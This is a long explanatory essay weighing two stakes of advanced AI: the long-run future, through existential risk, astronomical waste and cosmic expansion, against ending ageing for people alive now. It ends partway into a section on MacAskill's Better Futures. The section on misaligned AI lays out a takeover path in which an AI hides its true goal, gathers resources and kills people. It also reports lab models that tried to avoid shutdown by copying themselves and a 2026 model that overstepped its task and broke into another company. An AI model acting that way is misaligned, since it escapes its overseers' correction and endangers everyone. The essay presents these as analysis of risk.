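# The long-run future and the end of ageing: what is at stake in advanced AI

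## What are the two stakes?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may put two things at stake. The first is humanity's future, which could span billions of years but could be permanently cut off by a catastrophe caused by AI. The second is the life of each person now alive, because AI systems much more capable than any human scientist might find out how to stop people dying of old age and disease. Choices that make a catastrophe less likely, such as building the technology slowly, may also delay the cures until many of those people have died.

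Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. "Everyone" means different things in the two sentences. Yudkowsky and Soares mean all of humanity dying at once and leaving no descendants, while Bostrom means the eight billion or so people alive today, each dying in turn as humanity carries on. Much of the dispute is about how those two losses compare.

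### What a catastrophe could end

Physics limits how much of the universe anyone can affect. No influence travels faster than light, so an action can affect only the places and times that a light signal sent from it could reach, a region physicists call the future light cone. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away, so an action on Earth today cannot change what happens there next month but could in principle change what happens there in ten years. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are receding from us faster and faster, and no signal sent now will ever reach some of them, as PBS's *How Far Beyond Earth Could Humanity Spread* explains for a lay audience. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part still within reach the "affectable universe" and distinguishes it from the observable universe, which includes places we can see but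 can never affect.

All this gives an upper limit, not a forecast. The most cautious estimate in Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, is that the stars of our own supercluster could support about 10²³ people at once. Because the future could hold so many people, some philosophers treat its loss as a different kind of event from even the worst wars and plagues. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might, for example, fund defences against engineered plagues because a plague that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-run future is the main priority in many decisions.

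The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. It means a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. An asteroid big enough to kill every human is the obvious example. The second half of the definition covers disasters that would leave people alive but still take away nearly everything the future could have held. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last people starve. Humanity lost its future when the regime became secure, long before the extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds the example of a nuclear war whose survivors live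 at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

The word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition causes a problem if the regime has a slight chance of falling. If it does fall, the loss was temporary, so it seems that no existential catastrophe took place, although everyone had just as much reason to prevent the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of *expected* value, meaning the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, if a flourishing future had a 50% chance before the regime and has a 1% chance after, then 98% of the expected value from that future has gone, even if the regime later falls. An event can also raise expected value enormously, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

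Greaves also points out that there would be no need to mourn if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species. More controversially, she says the same of a takeover by some other kind of being, including artificial intelligence, if the successors had the intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel) that make a human future worth having. On her account, we should avoid the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, or something about as bad. So the future could in theory keep most of its value even if every human now alive died to make way for it.

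### The machine that could do either

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from chemistry to military strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. The statistician I. J. Good described a superintelligent machine in 1965 and argued that it would matter so much because designing machines is itself intellectual work, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Bostrom does not draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence in his 2026 paper, because his argument does not depend on where it falls.

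Whether such a system would help people or kill them depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example of failed alignment, the makers of a superintelligence tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine understands the request and has no malice, but its makers gave it only one goal and forgot the others that any human would have taken for granted.

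Yudkowsky argued early on that writing out the missing rules would not solve the problem, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom's account of the movement in which both men worked. He thought simple injunctions such as "do not harm humans" would have deadly consequences that nobody intended. He wanted instead to build a system that would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect, and then act on that.

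### One painless extinction, two ways to count

Suppose that every human being dies tonight in their sleep, without fear or pain. How bad is that?

Philosophers who take a person-affecting view care about how people fare who already exist or will exist whatever we do. For them, the loss is the years that the dead would otherwise have lived. In 2003, Bostrom put this at an average of 40 years for each of about six billion people. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the same average gives roughly 330 billion years of life. He described a loss of that size as a very large disaster, in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and one that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh against others.

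On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who might or might not come to exist add value just as present lives do. Someone who holds this view counts the same 330 billion years, plus every later life that extinction would prevent, for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. If that is a very long time, the 330 billion years are a tiny fraction of the total loss. Greaves uses the same case to measure the value of humanity's future, which she equates with the value that would be lost if humanity went "immediately, but painlessly, extinct".

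In practice, the person-affecting view narrows to people alive now, for a reason Bostrom gives in a footnote. Almost any action that changes the world much will also change who meets whom and when they conceive, so that different sperm fertilise different eggs and different children are born. Which people exist in the distant future therefore depends almost entirely on what we do, and an action can seldom make a particular one of them better or worse off.

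Neither way of counting settles for everyone how bad extinction would be. Greaves notes that person-affecting theories have less clear implications for extinction than a simple sum of all welfare does. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not think early extinction is bad at all, and some writers would welcome it for the sake of the animals that humans harm. She adds that even these people tend to dread a permanent worldwide tyranny, which is one reason to define "existential catastrophe" more broadly than extinction.

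The figure of 40 years also depends on people continuing to age. If medicine could stop ageing, each sleeper might be losing centuries, and the painless catastrophe would become far worse on the person-affecting view too. Bostrom made this point in 2003. He thought it unwarranted to give the necessary breakthroughs less than, say, a 1% chance of arriving within present lifetimes, given how poorly people have forecast technology in the past. That poor record is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is weak evidence about how likely the breakthroughs are. On the person-affecting view, the hope of ending ageing is a reason for both caution and speed, because living people would have more to lose from a catastrophe and from waiting.

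Suppose humanity delays its transition to advanced technology by eighty years, then completes it smoothly. On the impersonal view, very little is lost, since eighty years is brief compared with a future of billions of years. On the person-affecting view, today's people may lose nearly everything that was on offer, because almost all of them will have died first. Bostrom recognised in 2002 that this creates a problem for his definition of existential disaster. If a desirable future is partly one that contains as many as possible of the people living today, then a smooth transition eighty years late would count as an existential disaster, unless a breakthrough in life extension or the freezing of the dead for later revival allowed them to be part of it. He called the question of whether to define a desirable future this way profound, and left it unresolved.

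### One movement behind the fear and the hope

Bostrom, who named existential risk, also worried that living people would miss the future. The two concerns are connected through transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other biological limits. For example, a transhumanist would want a woman of eighty to be free to take a treatment that gave her back the heart and muscles she had at twenty-five. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* says that understanding and reducing existential risks was a "central preoccupation" for some transhumanists, and it names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom. The 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration lists reducing existential risks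 and preserving life and health in the same sentence, as urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding.

The overlap extends beyond membership to ideas. Drexler's molecular nanotechnology, if anyone could build it, might abolish most disease and ageing, and it might also let people produce vast arsenals very quickly. In 2002 Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first on his list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In 2003 nanotechnology was his example of a breakthrough that might let people halt and reverse ageing. His early categories of existential risk also show the movement's influence. He defined a "crunch", for instance, as an outcome in which human life continues but humanity can never develop into "posthumanity", which made failing to transcend human biology a catastrophe by definition.

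A reader can accept the concept of existential risk without sharing that ambition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord speak only of value, "whatever it is we care about", and Greaves's examples concern population and welfare. Two writers outside transhumanism, the philosopher John Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees, also wrote about threats to human survival and rated them as highly significant. Steve Fuller, a writer sympathetic to transhumanism, objected in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom's conception of existential risk is "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat.

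The shared origin of these two ideas does not determine whether they are true, but it does mean that both assume technology can become powerful enough to remake biology and settle the fate of the species. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever become that powerful has reason to discount both stakes, though not necessarily equally. An AI too weak to cure ageing might still be strong enough to keep a dictator in power.

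### The price of waiting

If safety research makes progress, a superintelligence built later is less likely to be a catastrophe, and Bostrom accepts that this argument for delay has force. He objects to comparing AI development to Russian roulette, because a player who declines to pull the trigger is perfectly safe. He prefers to compare it to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but the disease may kill the patient first, even though the risk on any particular day is small enough to ignore. Never building superintelligence would not make humanity safe either, because other technologies would still pose some existential risk.

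People often quote about 170,000 deaths a day as the harm of waiting, and the figure is accurate as a count of deaths. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations projections, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. The 2025 edition gives 172,975 a day for that year, and Our World in Data's *Births and deaths* also puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million. The toll will rise as the population grows and ages. The same UN series projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100, or nearly 340,000 a day.

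The figure needs more care as a measure of the harm from delay, because it covers deaths from every cause, including accidents, violence, and infections that bed nets and vaccines can already prevent. Old age accounts for a growing part of the total. In 1995, 17% of deaths came at age 80 or above, and the UN expects more than half to do so by the late 2050s, according to the press release *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (Scoop, 2024). A day's delay in building superintelligence causes a full day's deaths only if the resulting medicine would eventually prevent nearly all of them and nothing else would have done so in the meantime. Prevent here means postpone, since people who never aged would still have accidents; in Bostrom's 2026 model, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. A slow rollout of the treatments makes less difference than one might expect,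 because a delay at the start pushes the whole rollout back by the same amount.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that a year's delay would lose about 63 million lives. If AI killed everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people would die. On a crude count of present lives alone, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of that outcome by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point, and a decade's delay would need a cut of nearly eight points. If the count also includes later generations, a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

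## How large could the future be, and why does that favour safety over speed?

How much smaller depends on how many people could live later if humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom made a rough estimate of this number for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He left out the rest of the universe because he wanted a lower bound. He made one estimate for minds running on computers and another for people with ordinary bodies.

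### From stars to lives

Bostrom takes the supercluster to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second, so ten trillion of them could carry out 10⁵⁵. The human brain is typically estimated to perform 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so these computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at the same time. If each mind lives for a century, humanity forgoes 10³⁸ lives for every century it leaves the stars unused. A century is about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

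For the biological version, he assumes that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth today. Ten trillion stars could then support 10²³ people at once, which is his cautious figure, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives.

The number of stars is probably the firmest of these inputs, and the 10⁴² operations per star is the weakest. Bostrom took that figure from an unpublished 2002 manuscript by R. J. Bradbury, and it depends on the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler described and nobody has built. The figure for the brain is uncertain too, although a thousandfold error would still leave 10³⁵ minds. The estimate also holds only if a computer simulating a brain would have experiences. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, this requires that consciousness depend on how the brain is organised to function, regardless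 of what it is made of. If that is wrong, the number of digital lives at stake is zero. Bostrom simply supposes the 10¹⁰ people per star and does not say where they would live.

Bostrom could have used a much higher figure from Milan Ćirković, who speculated, from the rate at which usable energy runs down, that at least 10⁴⁶ lives are lost with each century of delay. Bostrom thought this unsuitable for a lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could put all of that energy to good use, and no known technology could come close to doing so. The estimates for a single supercluster differ by a factor of 10²³. Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter for his argument, only that they are huge.

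Bostrom's later estimates count total lives instead of lives lost per second. The most cautious one, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumes no space travel. Barring disaster, Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If a billion people lived on it at any time, for a hundred years each, 10¹⁶ people would still be to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. The EA Forum also reports a much larger estimate by Bostrom, in which humanity reaches between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, enough to support about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The biological figure fits the one from 2003 quite well. A population of 10²³ that lasted a billion years would add up to 10³⁰ lives, and the later estimate includes at least a hundred thousand times as many stars, which would raise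 the total to at least 10³⁵.

### How far anyone could travel

Only the stars that someone could reach are worth counting. Ord calculates how far anyone could travel from the standard model of cosmology, in which space expands faster and faster. On a map that shows every distant galaxy where it is today, a light year of travel covers less and less distance as space stretches. Once distances between galaxies have doubled, a ray of light crosses only half a light year of the map each year, and once they have doubled again, only a quarter. In the long run distances double every 12 billion years, so the ray's yearly progress shrinks towards zero. Its total progress is the integral of c/a(t) from now into the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space compared with today. This integral is finite, so light that sets out today can never reach galaxies that are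 now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

Ord estimates that this sphere, the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe, but at least a hundred million times as many stars as Bostrom counted in 2003.

Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies than light could. A ship that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could go a tenth as far, which means a thousandth of the volume and about 20 million galaxies. A civilisation whose ships travelled at less than about 0.2% of the speed of light might never leave the Milky Way. Ships would also have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies, then slow down and build a settlement when they arrived. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. This is a problem for Bostrom's biological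 estimate, which seems the cautious one but requires human bodies around ten trillion stars. Alien civilisations may also have settled some of these galaxies already. Bostrom kept to one supercluster partly because it is harder to be confident that a larger region is still unsettled.

### Why the numbers do not call for haste

If every second of delay means at least ten trillion fewer lives, speeding up technology seems to do more good than almost anything else. Bringing the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second would add over a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth. Bostrom points out that people need not be utilitarians to take this argument seriously. They need only think that a good life counts just as much when many others are also happy, and just as much if it comes later.

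But a larger future also makes it worse never to arrive. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce an amount of value v each year for T years. Arriving D years late loses v × D. A probability p of never arriving loses, on average, p × v × T. The two losses are equal when

D = p × T.

The value per year cancels out because the size of the population multiplies both sides of the comparison. Only the length of the future, T, matters, not whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian should put reducing existential risk first and speed a very distant second. He reaches no such simple conclusion for a person-affecting utilitarian.

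If the future lasts a billion years, a decade's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. On a crude count of only the lives of people alive today, the delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight percentage points.

The exchange rate shrinks in proportion if the future is shorter. One percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of delay if humanity's future lasted a million years, a typical lifespan for a species, and a century if it lasted 10,000 years. Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive some discounting of later goods, but a constant rate of 1% a year would cut the ten million years to about one year, because everything beyond the first few centuries would count for almost nothing. Ord rejects this kind of discounting in his work on the long-run future. He argues that people should count equally whenever they live, and cites evidence that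 people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations.

The formula also leaves out any danger from the wait itself. Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, and notes that typical mammal species survive for about 10,000 centuries. Suppose humanity faces a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and that spreading to other stars would remove it. After about 10,000 years of waiting, the accumulated risk would reach one percentage point and cancel the safety gained by waiting. Risks that humans create would cancel it sooner. Someone who accepts Bostrom's exchange rate should therefore not plan to wait ten million years. The rate implies that lost time matters little by itself, but leaves open whether a given delay makes humanity safer.

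### What cosmic expansion takes each year

Galaxies move out of reach while humanity waits. *Astronomical Waste* gives no figure for this loss, but Ord's calculations do. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the radius of the affectable universe as a "travel distance budget". Each stage of a mission uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time, and so does a year spent on Earth before the launch. The radius, about 16.5 billion light years, therefore shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportional loss of volume is about three times as large, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year.

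He gives the following losses for longer delays. They apply to light and, in nearly the same proportions, to any ship that travels faster than 2% of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together |

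Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, grants that this might push people towards "a grand strategy of haste", but he thinks it should not, because what matters is the share of our potential that we lose. A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until the launch, or improves what people do in each galaxy, by the same proportion. At that rate, losing 1% of the volume takes 50 million years, so by this measure a percentage point of safety justifies five times as much delay as Bostrom's rule allows.

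The researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar answer without detailed cosmology, according to the EA Forum's entry. The universe has existed for more than 10 billion years, so it probably does not lose much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, or about a billionth over a decade. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the risk would have to be vastly smaller for the loss from delay to be greater.

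Bostrom also worried that stars are burning their fuel while nobody uses the light. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would therefore lose little by having missed the starlight. It might even prefer to save its fuel. Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so the same fuel could in principle run far more computation hundreds of billions of years from now. Some researchers question whether waiting would help, and Ord warns that perhaps no hardware would work reliably in such cold.

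These distances are all based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. Ord wrote in 2021 that the best measurements agreed with this to within about 10%, but that some evidence cast doubt on the standard model. The limits would be roughly similar under any model in which expansion keeps accelerating at a moderate rate. If the acceleration is not real or does not last, the limits may not apply.

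### Ways to change the course of history

Bostrom compares arriving sooner with arriving at all. There are other ways to improve the long-run future, and Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a method for comparing them. He plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment against time. For a classical utilitarian, that value is all the happiness minus all the suffering, but other people could include knowledge, art or equality. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by the length of time it covers. The graph leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break.

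Ord then considers four small changes to the curve. An advancement slides it to the left, so that everything happens a little earlier. A speed-up squeezes it horizontally, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100, and what would have taken 1,010 takes 1,000. A gain lifts the whole curve by a fixed amount. Saving a species from extinction might do this, if each further year of its existence adds the same value. An enhancement multiplies the curve's height by a fixed factor, as might happen if humanity permanently adopted better values.

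In the table, v₀ is the value per year now, v₁ the value per year at the end, v̄ the average, and T the length of the future in years. D is how many years an advancement brings things forward, k is the size of a gain, and g is a factor slightly greater than 1.

| Change | Effect on the value of the future |
| --- | --- |
| Advancement, with the end date fixed | (v₁ − v₀) × D |
| Speed-up, with the end date fixed | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T |
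| Gain | k × T |
| Enhancement | (g − 1) × v̄ × T |
| Raising the chance of survival by a factor g | (g − 1) × v̄ × T |

Suppose that humanity moves a year ahead but still ends on the same date. It skips one year at today's level and gains one at the final level, while every level in between lasts as long as before. The improvement is therefore the value of one final year minus the value of one present year, which is why T does not appear in the advancement formula. A future a thousand times as long makes survival a thousand times as valuable, but it makes an advancement more valuable only if the extra time lets humanity reach a higher final level.

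Ord gives the example of raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81%. That multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. To do as much good, an advancement would have to bring progress forward by about 1.25% of the length of humanity's future, assuming that humanity spends most of that future on a high plateau. If the future lasts a million years, that is 12,500 years of progress. Ord thinks that moving the world ahead by a single year might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year. In a million-year future, a year's advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which he thinks is much easier to achieve. This is a judgement, and he does not measure the effort either would take, but the gap is wide enough that his estimates could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

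On some curves, an advancement would be worth more than improving safety. The final level would have to be far above the average, or humanity would have to reach a very high, narrow peak early. Ord classes Bostrom's 2003 case as a temporary advancement, which brings forward the spread through space but does not change when the stars burn out. Its value depends on the height of the peak, which is why the number of lives lost per second of delay is so enormous, but it does not grow with the time humanity spends there.

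In theory, enhancements can be worth as much as survival, since the two formulas are the same, but in practice many improvements would have happened anyway. If one scientist misses a discovery, another usually makes it later, so the first scientist's contribution lasts only for the years in between. Ord makes the same point about speed-ups. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that whoever started it first only made it happen sooner. But humanity cannot, by definition, make up the loss from an existential catastrophe, so preventing one has a lasting effect unless something else would have prevented it or another catastrophe soon follows.

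### When progress brings the end closer

The advancement formula depends on humanity ending on the same date however fast it develops. It is fairly safe to assume that humanity will end at some point. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that no civilisation can last forever if dark energy is constant, though they allowed that such a remote limit may be of more philosophical than practical interest. The value of progress depends on whether faster development would change when humanity ends.

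Faster progress doesn't change the date of extinction if the cause is an asteroid or the Sun burning out. But suppose some future technology is so destructive and so easy to obtain that extinction soon follows its discovery. Moving all progress forward by a year then also moves extinction forward by a year. Humanity reaches each later level of prosperity sooner, stays there just as long, and gets no extra year at the end. The only net change is that humanity loses one year at today's level, or −v₀ × D, where v₀ is today's level and D is the length of the advance. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving (*On the Value of Advancing Progress*, 2024).

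Ord thinks both kinds of ending are plausible. Progress could hasten endings such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy. Historians may be right that progress has made lives much better on average, but their evidence does not show which kind of ending lies ahead. Ord thinks economists have mostly missed the problem because they model progress as continuing for ever, so that shifting the curve earlier always adds more progress. He stresses that he is not claiming progress is bad, only that the usual argument for advancing it is incomplete.

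One way to repair the argument is to allow for both kinds of ending. Let q be the probability that the end date is fixed. The expected benefit of a one-year advance is q × (v₁ − v₀) − (1 − q) × v₀, which simplifies to q × v₁ − v₀ and is positive when q exceeds v₀/v₁. If final years will be ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed date is enough, as Ord says in a note. With Bostrom's 10²³ people, and value in proportion to population, a chance of about one in ten trillion would be enough, as long as the last years were as crowded as the peak. So anyone who expects an astronomically large future has good reason to think that advancing progress is worth something. It is still worth very little compared with survival, because the year gained is one out of a million or a billion.

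Progress could do much more good if it made humanity safer. Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the danger builds up for as long as humanity remains exposed, so reaching a proper defence a year sooner removes a year of risk. A transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as inventing a dangerous technology, and taking that step a year earlier does not avoid the risk. For someone who expects a very long future, reducing state risks is a far better argument for speed than the lives lost per second of delay. Ord finds the idea intriguing but doubts that it can justify advancing progress in general, since natural risks are small and progress appears to be adding larger ones.

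Ord sees more promise in advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress. Better defensive technology or wiser institutions might lower the risk of catastrophe, and moral progress might improve the values that guide humanity from then on. These benefits would grow with the length of the future, as the benefits of survival do. But if advancing everything at once would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the other parts is probably even worse, and it may be right to delay some science, technology and economic growth. Ord admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable for people who, like him, favour progress in general.

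## Why might the development of AI settle how that future goes?

Advanced AI, like an engineered plague, could end humanity's future. But people who survived a plague would be free to rebuild as they liked, whereas AI could also determine who or what runs the civilisation that survives its arrival, and keep them in charge for a very long time. Humanity might then lose most of its future without anyone dying.

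### Extinction through misaligned AI

Suppose a company trains an AI system that surpasses every human at planning, programming and persuasion. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so the system may acquire a goal that only resembles the one its makers intended. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is an extreme case. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach after a shutdown. The system therefore has reason to gather resources and to hide its real goal until nobody can stop it. Once in control, it kills people because they might interfere, or they die because it uses up the land and energy they need to live.

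Researchers have seen weak versions of the middle steps. In laboratory tests, AI models have learned to seek power and have tried to avoid shutdown, for instance by trying to copy themselves to another server, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. Business Today reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model went beyond its assigned task and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. These cases show systems overstepping their instructions, but not a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the break-in, judged that AI systems were getting closer to the abilities needed for a loss of control but were still far from them.

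The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI couldn't want to kill anyone unless it had desires. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls his earlier objections "layer-1" arguments, which are those that occur to people first and already have well-known answers. One answer to this objection is that a chess program can block all of a king's escape squares without wanting anything.

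A hostile system would also need the means to kill. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) thinks four types of skill would be enough, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and coordinating many agents. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, believes companies already train for very similar abilities.

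The physical steps are harder to fill in. In one scenario, an AI secretly spreads a bioweapon and later triggers it with a chemical spray; in another, it tricks two nuclear powers into war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, as Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports. They warned that this could change if militaries included AI in the chain of decision or if it gained unauthorised access. RAND also thought AI might transform pathogen design, but it pictured humans carrying out the attack. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, expects bottlenecks that will take years to overcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. A chess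 novice can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves will do it, but an AI that had to act through laboratories, factories or armies would face delays that don't arise in chess.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe one way humanity could avoid extinction, the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people succeed in giving it human values. They doubt that this will work, partly because they expect AI systems to form conflicting goals. Humanity would also survive if AI never became powerful enough to destroy it, or if people could always switch it off in time. Extinction requires every step leading to it to happen, so it is prevented if any one step fails. But at least one step has to fail for every sufficiently powerful system that anyone ever builds.

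### Survival without control

People could also hand over control gradually, without any AI rebelling, through steps that could each make sense to whoever took them. A firm that lets AI make its purchasing decisions may outcompete one that waits for a manager's approval, and banks, ministries and armies face similar pressure. As AI does more of the work, governments depend less on people's labour and taxes, and strikes give workers less leverage. Eventually people may not understand the systems that feed them well enough to run them again.

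Some safety researchers call this enfeeblement, and Hindustan Times compares it to *WALL-E*, a film in which machines attend to helpless humans' every need. Others have speculated that AI systems might keep people as pets or re-engineer them into something new. One step in this argument is weak, because societies do sometimes refuse to delegate a decision even when delegating would be cheaper, as when they keep juries. Such refusals are harder to sustain if rival countries choose to delegate.

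This outcome affects the two stakes differently. An AI that looked after people well might cure ageing and give everyone now alive centuries of comfort, so on the person-affecting view they might gain far more than they lost. On the impersonal view, the AI's use of the rest of the reachable universe matters most.

### A few people with lasting power

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can disobey, desert or strike. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove this check on their power. A small group with the best systems could break into its rivals' networks, watch the whole population and put down revolts without anyone else's consent. Alignment would not prevent this, because the systems would be doing what their owners wanted.

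For this reason, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, as he told Shapira in the interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. People who fear misaligned AI usually want more of that research, but Casper worries relatively little about extinction through rogue superintelligence. He fears that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public grows feeble. He also supports a pause in AI development, which makes his position consistent, because the research isn't needed if nobody is building superintelligence. If development continues, less alignment research might make a seizure of power harder but would make a rogue system more likely.

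Fear that someone else will use AI to establish a dictatorship also speeds up the race. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people at Anthropic and OpenAI keep developing AI mainly because they expect Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build superintelligence if they do not (Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*).

### How a regime could last

Regimes have usually ended because rulers died, heirs quarrelled, officials reinterpreted the founding doctrine, or neighbours invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove such causes. The result would be lock-in, in which some values, rulers or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

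Finnveden and colleagues start from the fact that computers can copy information exactly and correct errors as they arise. The founders of a regime could therefore store a detailed statement of their values, or even a digital mind that understood what they meant, and consult it whenever a new case came up. AI police and soldiers with the same goals would not defect. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster. If the regime began with enough power that no rival could overthrow it, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, which does not mean that anyone will do it.

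A cure for ageing could save people alive today, but it could also make it easier to lock in a bad government, since a ruler who did not age would need no heir. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the course of the future, along with a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, and institutions that AGI enforces.

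Nobody has tested any of this. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a fuller argument, but it too is about machines that do not exist.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Even if he is right, most of the variance would remain in 2100.

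### A good future that misses most of its value

Some philosophers think that locking in even apparently good values could lose most of the value the future could have. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) expresses the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and *F* is the average value of the future if we do, as a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve.

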